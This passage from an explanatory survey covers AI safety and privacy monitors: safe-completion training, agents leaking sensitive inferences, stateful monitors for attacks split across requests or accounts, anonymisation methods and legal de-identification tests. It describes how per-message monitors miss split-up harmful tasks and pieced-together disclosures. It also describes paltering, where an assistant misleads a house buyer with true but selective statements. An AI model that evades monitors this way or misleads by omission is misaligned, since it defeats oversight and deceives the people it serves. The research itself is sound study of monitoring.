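Lenin and colleagues corrected this with 106,043 new training examples, in which each safe answer was paired with an unsafe one written for the same prompt. The unsafe answers were needed because the developers had earlier labelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe counterparts, and the monitor began to treat whole topics as safe. False positives halved, but the monitor caught 17 percentage points less of the harm. After the full correction, false positives on six public benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912. The developers had based some of the new examples on the monitor's mistakes on those same benchmarks, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

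### Judging the output instead of the user's intent

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about prompts when it changed how it trains its models. Its older models learned to decide from a request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this was by comparing two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one, although the information would have been equally useful to a dangerous reader in both cases.

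The alternative, which OpenAI calls safe-completions, trains a model to be as helpful as it can without producing unsafe output. During training, each response earns the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe answer that offers useful alternatives might earn 0.6. (These scores are invented.) The model therefore has a reason to look for something safe and useful to say, and little reason to guess what the user is planning.

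Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. The remaining unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful. On biology questions where a detailed answer could be dangerous, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5, which OpenAI trained for safe completion, carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. But GPT-5 was also generally more capable, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

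OpenAI's version of judging the output is closer to the inference standard than to the literal one. The models that score safety and helpfulness receive the prompt as well as the response. Under OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing, the test is whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which depends on what a reader could do with it. Apparent intent still matters in one case, when a user plainly states a wish to hurt people. The model should then refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. The argument for safe-completions is therefore an argument against guessing at motives, and it doesn't justify hiding the conversation from a monitor.

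It is also unclear how to recognise a safe output. OpenAI's approach often allows a general answer where a detailed one would be dangerous, but leaving out the details may not be enough. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. General answers to the ambiguous requests were often unsafe even when they gave no instructions, because they could still reveal how something works or where it is weak. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task were unsafe much less often. The models were also less likely to stay safe across all three versions when the task was to explain or troubleshoot something than when it was to write a step-by-step plan, although a plan looks more like dangerous instructions. A language model graded all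 the responses, so these results depend on what it counted as harmful.

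## Can a monitor catch harmless-looking disclosures that add up?

A monitor that reads the whole conversation still usually judges one answer at a time, so it would pass each of the three messages that together gave away Maria's surprise party. Intelligence analysts use the term "mosaic effect" for unclassified details that together reveal classified information. Glukhov and colleagues showed that answers to related harmless questions can leak dangerous knowledge past filters that judge each answer alone. How hard such a disclosure is to catch depends largely on whether the AI model or its reader combines the pieces.

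### When the agent combines the pieces

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, studied compositional leakage in agents, which are language models that can use tools such as calendars and search engines. A case must meet three conditions. The conclusion is sensitive, no single source supports it, and some combination of sources does. If $S$ is the sensitive conclusion, $I$ the user's request and $O$ the set of tool results $o_1, \dots, o_N$, the second and third conditions are

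$$(I, \{o_i\}) \nvdash S \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad (I, M) \vdash S \ \text{ for some } M \subseteq O \text{ with } |M| \geq 2$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that the evidence supports the conclusion with high confidence. Language models made that judgment, and people checked a sample.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to process a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge in the bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". It infers that the user may be job-hunting and includes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager. Nobody has tampered with the tools or tried to trick the assistant.

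The second condition is a matter of degree. A manager who saw only the search would have some reason to wonder. The example counts as compositional because the search alone doesn't justify high confidence. If the confidence threshold were lower, it might count as an ordinary leak from one source.

Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 such cases, called TOP-Bench, and tested six models on them. Each case offers six tools, and between two and five of them return a fragment of the secret alongside facts the task requires. An agent therefore has to see the fragments to do the task, but it doesn't have to state what they imply. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Leakage rose as the secret was spread over more sources, from 78.7% with two to 93.4% with five.

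Two models' answers to the same case show how little the disclosure contributed. The task was to check whether an anonymised record matched an identity check. GPT-5.4 reported only that the two matched. Qwen3-32B also explained that a marker in the record referred to custody and a court outcome, which nobody had asked about.

Because every case contains a secret by design, the 88.6% doesn't show how often agents leak in ordinary use. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other agent tests, where the agent completed its task in 67 of 87 privacy violations. A simple keyword filter typically could not have detected the leaked information.

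Instructions helped only a little. Qiao and colleagues told four of the models to disclose only what the task needed, to consider the recipient and purpose, or to follow privacy law. Leakage fell from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%. The instructions worked better when the models reasoned before answering, but leakage was still 69.8% with the best one. Training worked better than instructions on a separate set of 500 cases, cutting Qwen3-32B's leakage from 78.4% to 64.8%, compared with 74.0% for the best instruction. The trained model still completed 97.4% of the tasks, so it didn't reduce leakage simply by refusing.

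In all these cases the agent draws the conclusion and states it in a single answer, so a monitor doesn't have to combine anything. It could flag the expense report for its words alone if it had the information that the manager shouldn't learn about the job search. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, uses "composition" only for disclosures that emerge from two or more responses together. Those are harder to catch because no single response contains the secret.

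### When the reader combines them

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested the harder case, where disclosures that look harmless separately add up to something private. In one of their examples, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third knows about insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he is probably worried about his heart, though none of the agents says so.

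The defending agents had to stop sensitive inferences like this one while allowing harmless ones that also required several answers. Patil and colleagues compared six defences in 119 scenarios. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed to get the secret, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner succeeded.

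| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each answer alone | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also has a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Has the list and remembers earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Has both and estimates what the questioner knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
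| Has both and takes several votes from one defender | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Has both, pools histories and lets all defenders vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

The defence in the first row is less effective than it looks. Against Qwen3-32B, the questioner failed in 31.1% of the sensitive scenarios and 31.1% of the harmless ones. The defence evidently wasn't distinguishing between them, and most of the "blocked" secrets were probably ordinary mistakes by the questioner. The same is true of Gemini. Only GPT-5 protected secrets selectively when it judged each answer alone.

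A record of the conversation is useful only to a model that can work out what the record implies. Adding earlier questions made little difference to the two weaker defenders, slightly lowering Qwen3-32B's blocking rate and raising Gemini's by about five points, but it raised GPT-5's from 75.9% to 92.1%.

Asking the defender to estimate what the questioner already knew helped the weaker models much more. Before each reply, the defender considers which pieces the questioner probably has and whether the reply would complete a sensitive combination. This is close to the inference standard, applied to what this particular questioner could infer. It blocked 89–97% of the sensitive inferences, but it also blocked many harmless ones, and Gemini's success rate on the harmless inferences fell to 52.9%.

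Pooling histories reduced this overblocking. The defenders show one another their exchanges with the questioner and vote on each reply, and a single vote against blocks it. Some of the benefit may come from voting more than once, since a single Qwen3-32B defender that voted several times did about as well overall as the group. For GPT-5, memory alone was roughly as good as pooling. With at most 119 scenarios per condition, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

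Patil and colleagues gave the questioner, another copy of Qwen3-32B, a correct plan for reaching each answer, to approximate the most that could leak. A real questioner who had to discover how the pieces fit might learn less. But every defence except the first received a list of the combinations to protect, and a monitor in daily use rarely has one. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that agents may discover new sources while they work, which makes such lists hard to write. It calls the problem "genuinely unsolved in the general case".

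### Charging each message for what it adds

The reader may also be a bystander. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested research agents that could search both a company's private documents and the web. The bystander, such as a search provider, saw only the web queries. In one example, an agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a company, Lee's Market, finds the answer in a private document, and then searches the web for its next question, which depends on that answer. The bystander can infer that traffic grew by 15%, although each query looks harmless on its own.

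To train an agent out of this habit, Gurung and colleagues first trained a classifier to estimate the probability $P$ that a set of queries leaks something private. It scores each new batch of queries, $w_i$, by itself and then together with recent earlier batches, a set called $W_i$:

$$c_{\text{direct}} = \max(0,\ P(w_i) - 0.5)$$

$$c_{\text{mosaic}} = \max\big(0,\ P(W_i) - \max(P(W_i \setminus w_i),\ 0.5)\big)$$

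Here $W_i \setminus w_i$ means the earlier batches. The agent's penalty is the larger of the two costs. As an invented example, suppose the earlier batches have a leak probability of 0.4, the new batch alone has 0.2, and all of them together have 0.9. The direct cost is zero, but the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the next batch raises the probability only from 0.9 to 0.92, its mosaic cost is 0.02, because the batches before it already account for most of the risk.

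With this penalty, a small Qwen model leaked private information in 6.5% of tasks, down from 34.0%, and the share of tasks it answered fully rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training for accuracy alone had increased leakage to 51.8%. The improved agent made more web queries than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%.

Gurung and colleagues used the classifier only in training. A live monitor could make the same calculation, but like the classifier, it would need a list of the private facts to protect. Its results would also depend on which model served as the reader. On a sample of 100 tasks, the model that had supplied the classifier's training labels found leaks in 7.3% of the trained agent's work, and Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3%.

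### What a monitor has to remember

The simplest memory a monitor can use is the conversation so far. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how much this helps with a related problem, in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. With false positives limited to 10%, a monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78.4% of these conversations, while one that read everything so far and judged the overall intent caught 95.6%.

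However, the monitor with memory was worse at timing its flags. Pramod and colleagues checked whether each monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. At best, this happened in 33.4% of cases for the monitor without memory and 16.6% for the one with memory, which usually flagged too early. When asked to rate the agent's latest action instead of the overall intent, the monitor with memory reached 43.3% and caught about as many conversations as before.

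A monitor can flag a conversation early without blocking it. *TRACE* (2026) rates the direction of a conversation, and its scale has a separate level for conversations that are heading towards harm but in which a helpful answer to the current message would still be harmless. A monitor could record that rating and wait. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor that can also ask about the user's purpose or limit the detail of an answer. In one example, it intervened on the two of five messages that concerned covert surveillance and let the others through.

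A conversation record doesn't help if the pieces are in different accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that connects them. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to a cluster of similar requests from other users. Once a cluster has enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related conversations together to decide whether they belong to one attack. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests because it compares each one with a limited number of clusters and seldom calls the language model.

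When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, this monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. A more sensitive setting caught 85.0% with 4.30% false positives, compared with 9.01% for an ordinary monitor that caught as many. Even a 4.30% rate would mean interrupting about 1,170 harmless conversations in one test stream, which contained 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. The monitor's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew.

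Clustering by similarity suits attacks whose parts share a subject. It may work less well for disclosures like the expense report, because a restaurant charge and a search about employment law seem unrelated until someone connects them.

Another way to fit a long history into a monitor is to summarise it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens and then summarises hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user. In its example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website, which could be a test of the site or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The difference may be visible only in the overall pattern. Staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm. But a summary leaves out details before anyone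 knows which ones will matter, and it could easily omit a lunch appointment. *Clio* (2024), an earlier Anthropic system, looks for patterns across many users in aggregated and anonymised data.

A monitor for a group of agents also has to record who received what. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, found that rearranging and enlarging such groups hardly changed how often protected information appeared, but disclosure to newly added agents rose from 0% to 52.2%. Their filter checks whether each recipient is allowed to have a piece of information before passing it on. It cut unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25% and preserved 94.1% of the permitted disclosures. Redacting everything sensitive protected secrets about equally well but preserved only 20.5% of the permitted disclosures. The filter judges each protected value separately, so it wouldn't catch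 several permitted values that together reveal something forbidden.

### The privacy cost of the record

A monitor that guards against compositional leakage has to collect the pieces it is meant to keep apart. When the defenders in Patil and colleagues' study pool their histories, each one sees what the others have disclosed, including facts from tables it couldn't otherwise read. The monitor's own reasoning can be sensitive too, because checking whether a set of messages reveals that someone is job-hunting may put that conclusion in its notes. Similarly, in TOP-Bench, 11% of 4,000 outputs from models that reasoned before answering revealed the secret in the reasoning trace but not in the answer.

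Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and point out that its mistakes affect people whose conversations end harmlessly. Most of the models they tried as monitors flagged 28–48% of the conversations in which the agent immediately refused a harmful request, even when the monitors were told to judge the agent's actions.

Customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI have objected to such records. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, on June 9, 2026 the company began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had previously not retained. It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default its staff couldn't read the data, and Anthropic logged every access by approved reviewers. Anthropic predicted that the policy would be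 unpopular, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Microsoft was among the companies that restricted internal use of the models, and Anthropic dropped the requirement in less than three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The Stack reported that the replacement policy still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they keep it in their own cloud accounts and decide how long to retain it.

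OpenAI had announced a similar arrangement in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. This keeps the content private from OpenAI's staff, but it also prevents them from checking whether an alert is a false positive unless the customer chooses to share the conversation. Separate storage may also make it harder to connect accounts that belong to different customers. Brown and colleagues' monitor connects accounts to find attacks that no single account reveals.

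## What has privacy protection learned about deleting words and preventing inferences?

Text anonymisation means changing a document so that readers can't tell whom it is about or learn private facts about them. Hospitals, for example, anonymise patient notes before sharing them. Researchers have tried this task by both the literal standard and the inference standard and scored both on the same texts, which gives a more direct comparison than tests of misuse filters do.

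### Deleting names, dates and places

In the older method, span removal, a program looks for stretches of text (spans) in listed categories, such as names, dates and places, and replaces each with a blank or a label like "[PERSON]". Some programs use dictionaries and fixed patterns, and others use models trained on marked-up documents.

Finding the words to delete is harder than it sounds. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) mentions that a model trained on one set of medical records found 39% of the names in a different hospital's nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%.

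Even a program that found every listed span would miss some clues. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a commenter who finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and mentions walking by to see it live after final exams. The comment names no place, so there is nothing to delete, but a reader who remembers the shark from the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show can work out that the commenter lived in Glendale, Arizona.

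Another of their examples shows how a score based on words can mislead. Someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. If a program deletes only the current age, its token recall, the share of revealing words it removes, is about one half. But the iPhone came out in 2007, so a reader who sees that the comment dates from 2023 can add 16 to 9. If the program deletes only the iPhone clue, the current age is still in the text. The protection is zero in both cases because either clue is enough to reveal the age. In the example of Maria's surprise party, by contrast, no single message gave the secret away.

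### Rewriting until the guesses fail

Staab and colleagues proposed a method called adversarial anonymisation, which uses one language model as the reader and another as the editor. The reader guesses the writer's personal attributes and explains which clues it used. The editor then removes those clues or makes them vaguer, and the reader tries again on the new version:

$$A_i = M_{\text{inf}}(t_i), \qquad t_{i+1} = M_{\text{anon}}(t_i, A_i)$$

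Here $t_i$ is the text in round $i$, $M_{\text{inf}}$ is the reader, $A_i$ is its set of guesses and $M_{\text{anon}}$ is the editor. The loop stops when the reader has no guesses left or after a fixed number of rounds. In one case, the editor removed direct references to the writer's sex in the first round. The reader then relied on subtler features of the language, and the editor changed those too.

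The main test used 426 profiles of real Reddit users and eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had removed spans of text. It guessed 45.3% correctly after three rounds of adversarial anonymisation and 41.6% after five. When the editor worked for five rounds without seeing any guesses, final accuracy was about ten percentage points higher, so much of the benefit came from showing the editor the guesses.

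Some of the remaining 41.6% has little to do with the text. After three rounds, GPT-4 still named the right country 46.1% of the time but the right city only 1.3%, and many users' countries are easy to guess on an English-language site. In other cases, the editor removed every mention that a writer was female, but the reader still guessed correctly because she was discussing shades of lipstick. Staab and colleagues were unsure whether to count such a text as anonymised. Measuring impermissible information leakage would partly settle the question, because this measure discounts what the reader already believed.

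GPT-4 was the reader in both the loop and the final test, which gave the method an advantage. Staab and colleagues also ran the final test with other readers, but they warn that a reader with more background knowledge could still succeed.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested readers of that kind. The study used 53 interviews, from a set of 1,250 published by Anthropic, in which an AI agent with web search had already identified the interviewee. After span removal with Microsoft's Presidio, three such agents still identified 26 to 40 of the 53 people. After Staab and colleagues' method, they identified 10 to 12. Because the study selected interviews that were already identifiable, these figures don't show how risky an ordinary interview is.

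Li and colleagues' own method left between 0 and 7 people identifiable. A model with web search first lists the details that could identify the particular person, beyond the usual eight attributes. The system then masks the risky spans, drafts several sets of replacements, and picks the draft that reveals least. If drafts tie, it picks the one that loses the least useful content. The web search runs only once, at the start, because Li and colleagues considered it too expensive to repeat in every round.

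### Protecting everyone in the text

Adversarial anonymisation normally protects one person, usually the writer. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to the other people a text mentions. They collected 144 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 synthetic online texts, which together contain 7,040 facts about 1,712 people. The facts fall into 15 categories, from names and phone numbers to age, sex and occupation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read anonymised versions of the rulings and of 151 online texts, picked out each person and inferred what it could about them. An exact answer counted as one recovered fact, and a partly right one, such as California when the answer was Los Angeles, counted as half.

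The main score is the share of all facts that the reader failed to recover:

$$\text{CPR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i O_i}$$

$O_i$ is the number of facts about person $i$ in the original, and $A_i$ is the number the reader still recovers. Suppose a ruling contains six facts about the applicant and two about a witness, and the reader recovers three about the applicant and both about the witness. The score is 1 − 5/8, or 37.5%, although the witness has no protection. Oh and colleagues therefore also average the scores person by person, which here gives 25%, the average of 50% for the applicant and 0% for the witness.

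They compared adversarial anonymisation with three other methods. Longformer is a trained span detector, DeID-GPT prompts a language model to find and redact listed categories, and DP-Prompt paraphrases the text with a lot of randomness to disguise the writer's style. In the table, every method except Longformer uses GPT-4.1, and usefulness is a score from 0 to 1 that combines readability, meaning and overlap with the original wording.

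| Method | Direct identifiers masked (rulings) | Facts protected (rulings) | Usefulness (rulings) | Facts protected (online texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 99.7% | 33.0% | 0.87 | 59.7% |
| DeID-GPT | 100% | 67.4% | 0.75 | 79.9% |
| DP-Prompt | 35.3% | 13.7% | 0.79 | 13.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 100% | 35.9% | 0.86 | 87.0% |

Longformer masked almost every direct identifier in the court rulings, yet the reader recovered two thirds of the facts. That figure doesn't measure how many people the reader could identify, because it counts every fact equally. Learning someone's sex from a "she" counts as much as learning their name.

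DeID-GPT also works from a list of categories, and it protected twice as many facts in the rulings as Longformer did. Longformer's poor result is therefore partly due to its detector, and a more capable model applying such a list can do much better. But DeID-GPT also had the lowest usefulness score in the table.

The method designed to prevent inferences ranked first on the online texts but did little better than Longformer on the rulings. One reason is that its reader guessed only about the applicant. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the method, it protected 47.2% of the applicant's facts and 36.2% of everyone's. In short posts, by contrast, protecting the writer often protects other people too. For example, changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" also hides Lisa. But even 47.2% is poor, so the narrow target can't be the whole explanation. The rulings are also about 15 times as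 long as the online texts, which gives a reader many more clues.

A monitor could fail in the same way. If it checks only what an answer reveals about the user, it will miss what the answer reveals about the user's sister.

### What rewriting costs

Deleting spans also damages a text, sometimes more than rewriting does. Staab and colleagues had 50 people rate 200 anonymised online comments and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Microsoft's tool, which removes spans, scored 0.38 for readability and 0.47 for preserving the meaning. Adversarial anonymisation, which rewrites the text, scored 0.89 and 0.73. However, its score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three.

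*Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loop of guessing and rewriting tends to go on too long. Because the reader's job is to guess, it continues even when the text offers little or no evidence, and the editor deletes whatever prompted the guess. The paper calls these unsupported guesses "ghost leaks". With a small model, Llama 3 8B, the rewriting reduced lively posts to vague summaries, which another model scored 3.5 out of 10 for preserving the meaning. Rewrites by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 5.4.

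They measure the problem as the usefulness lost in a round divided by the privacy gained:

$$\text{MRS}_t = \frac{\Delta C_t}{\Delta P_t}$$

$\Delta C_t$ is the fall in the usefulness score in round $t$, and $\Delta P_t$ is the fall in the reader's success rate. As an invented example, suppose an early round lowers the usefulness score by 0.05 and the reader's success rate from 45% to 30%. The ratio $\Delta C_t/\Delta P_t$ is then 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33. If a later round lowers usefulness by the same amount but the success rate only from 21% to 20%, the ratio is 5. When the editor is responding to a ghost leak, the text becomes less useful with almost no fall in the reader's success rate.

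Their remedy is a third model, the arbitrator, which rates how well the text supports each guess. The editor acts only on guesses with enough support, and the process stops when there are none. With Llama, the score for meaning doubled to 7.1, while the share of correct guesses rose only from 19.5% to 21.3%. With DeepSeek, the score for meaning rose to 7.8 and the share of correct guesses from 20.6% to 20.9%. On the original texts, 44.4% of guesses were correct.

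The arbitrator is far from precise. Human checkers found that about 58% of the guesses the Llama version accepted were genuine leaks. But it rejected fewer than 5% of the genuine ones, and accepting a false leak is a better error than rejecting a real one for a filter meant to prevent needless edits without exposing anyone. A monitor that blocks answers based on a model's guesses could use a similar check, since a ghost leak in a monitor would be a false positive.

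Duan and colleagues also object that sending private text to a company's model for anonymisation discloses it to that company, so they used models small enough to run on a consumer's computer.

### A list or an expert

Long before language models could guess anyone's age, legislators had to choose between listing the details to remove from a record and judging what a reader could infer from it. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets a hospital treat a record as de-identified under either approach, according to the federal rule in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*.

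The first route, called Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, full-face photographs and all parts of a date except the year. Some of its limits depend on how easily a reader could identify someone. The first three digits of a postal code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and ages may stay up to 89, because very old people are easier to pick out. "Now I am 25" could remain in a patient's record because the rule is meant to prevent identification, and an age of 25 doesn't identify anyone by itself.

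Safe Harbor is only partly a literal test. Even after deleting the required identifiers, a hospital fails the test if it has "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone, alone or combined with other information.

The other way is for a qualified expert to determine that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert considers whether an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the record together with other "reasonably available information". One sentence of the rule therefore covers all four choices that the designer of an inference-based monitor must make, including who the reader is and where to set the threshold. The expert must also document the analysis.

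In return for this work, the hospital can keep more of the record. HHS, the US health department, says the expert route permits disclosure "in any form" once the expert is satisfied. But NCVHS (2017), a committee that advises the department, called the list "the most commonly used approach". *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) says one attraction is that a method set by law reduces legal liability. It adds that shortened postal codes can make health research less accurate.

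The expert's threshold is open to dispute. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney complains that the regulation never defines an acceptable risk. Deven McGraw, then a senior health privacy official, replies that the rule never aimed for zero risk. Both points seem right. A numerical threshold would make experts' decisions more consistent, but setting it at zero would stop almost any detailed record from being shared.

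The rule also lets a hospital give researchers a "limited data set" that keeps towns, full postal codes and dates if they sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone. The law permits this more revealing text because the agreement restricts what readers may do with it.

### The motivated intruder

UK law has no equivalent of Safe Harbor. Instead, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator), describes a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent reader who wants to identify a person in the data. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The guidance, which is under review after a change in the law in 2025, now lists AI chatbots among the intruder's likely tools.

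An organisation has to consider only the means of attack that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. If the data are valuable, it should imagine a more capable intruder. A public release needs stronger protection than a release to a known group, because nobody can take it back.

An educated guess doesn't count as a disclosure, even when it is correct. In the ICO's example, a bike-sharing company publishes roughly how far each bike has travelled. Someone who knows a keen cyclist might guess which bike the cyclist used, but couldn't be certain because many bikes have similar totals. Duan and colleagues' arbitrator applies much the same principle when it rejects guesses that the text doesn't support.

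The answer can change while the kind of data stays the same. In another ICO example, a public authority releases statistics about a programme's participants for three years but refuses in the fourth because the programme has shrunk, a high-profile event has given people a reason to look for the participants, and press reports have made them easier to find.

In the UK, organisations must remove obvious identifiers they don't need, but the Information Commissioner's Office warns that this is not enough to make data anonymous. In the US, removing a list of identifiers can be enough.

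### The same data in different hands

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a text can be personal data for one reader and not for another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each had a random code in place of a name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Several contributors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

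The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) that coded data of this kind are not personal "in all cases and for every person". The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers by other means, such as checking the comments against other information. The court doesn't count a means of identification as reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

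The ruling limits how far an organisation can rely on a recipient's inability to identify people. If Deloitte passed the comments to somebody who could identify the writers, the comments would be personal data for that transfer. The SRB also couldn't excuse its failure to tell the writers about Deloitte by arguing that Deloitte couldn't identify them. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether the SRB itself could identify the writers. The court set aside a lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

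### From legal tests to monitors

These legal tests work because they limit what the reader is assumed to know and be able to do. Nobody can protect a text against every possible reader, but an organisation can ask whether a competent stranger with a search engine could identify someone from it, and sometimes the stranger could not. A company could define a monitor's readers similarly. For a public chatbot, the reader might be a motivated intruder with web access and another chatbot. For the assistant that wrote the expense report, the reader would be the manager who receives it, and the test would include what the manager already knows about the employee.

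The main argument for keeping a word list is that it is cheap, quick to apply and easy to audit. Staab and colleagues' most expensive version cost up to 3.5 cents per comment for each round, which is a small expense for a hospital preparing a research archive but a large one for a chatbot company with a billion messages to check. But the tests by Oh and colleagues and by Li and colleagues suggest that a monitor should use the list as the UK does, as a first step that can justify blocking an answer but can't show that the answer is safe.

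A monitor also lacks some of the law's advantages. HIPAA's expert can spend weeks on one dataset, while a monitor has seconds. A hospital can make researchers sign an agreement, but someone reading a chatbot's answer has usually promised nothing about the other people it mentions. The description of the reader also needs regular updating, because the 26 to 40 people whom agents identified after span removal might have been safe from a stranger with an ordinary search engine and an afternoon to search.

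## Should an honesty monitor count false statements or false beliefs?

An honesty monitor is meant to keep readers from believing something false, rather than from learning something true as a privacy monitor is. A text can cause a false belief without containing a false statement.

Suppose a house seller's assistant has a roofer's report. The roofer replaced some broken tiles in March but found rotting timbers underneath, and expects the whole roof to need replacing within two years. A buyer asks about the roof's condition. The assistant answers that a roofer replaced the broken tiles in March and that no water has come in since. When the buyer asks about a guarantee, the assistant says the new tiles are guaranteed for ten years. All of this is true, but the buyer concludes that the roof is sound.

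The assistant misleads mainly by never mentioning the timbers. The details it gives about the tiles and the guarantee emphasize only the good news. By adding that no water has come in, it also implies that the repair solved the problem, which is what Grice called an implicature. Researchers call such talk paltering, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) defines as making technically true statements that mislead because the speaker intentionally leaves out important context.

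A fact-checking monitor splits an answer into separate claims and compares each with a trusted record. It would find three claims about the roof, match all three to the roofer's report, and pass the answer. This method doesn't check whether the answer omits facts in the report.

A text can contain every relevant fact and still mislead, so even a stricter monitor that also checked for missing facts could miss some misleading texts. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as enrolling more families in an insurance plan. Both kinds of summary included more than 98% of the facts, but those written for a goal put favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones more often, by about 11 percentage points on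 average, and used more flattering wording. For example, one summary described the most a family might have to pay in a year under a plan as "just $8,900".

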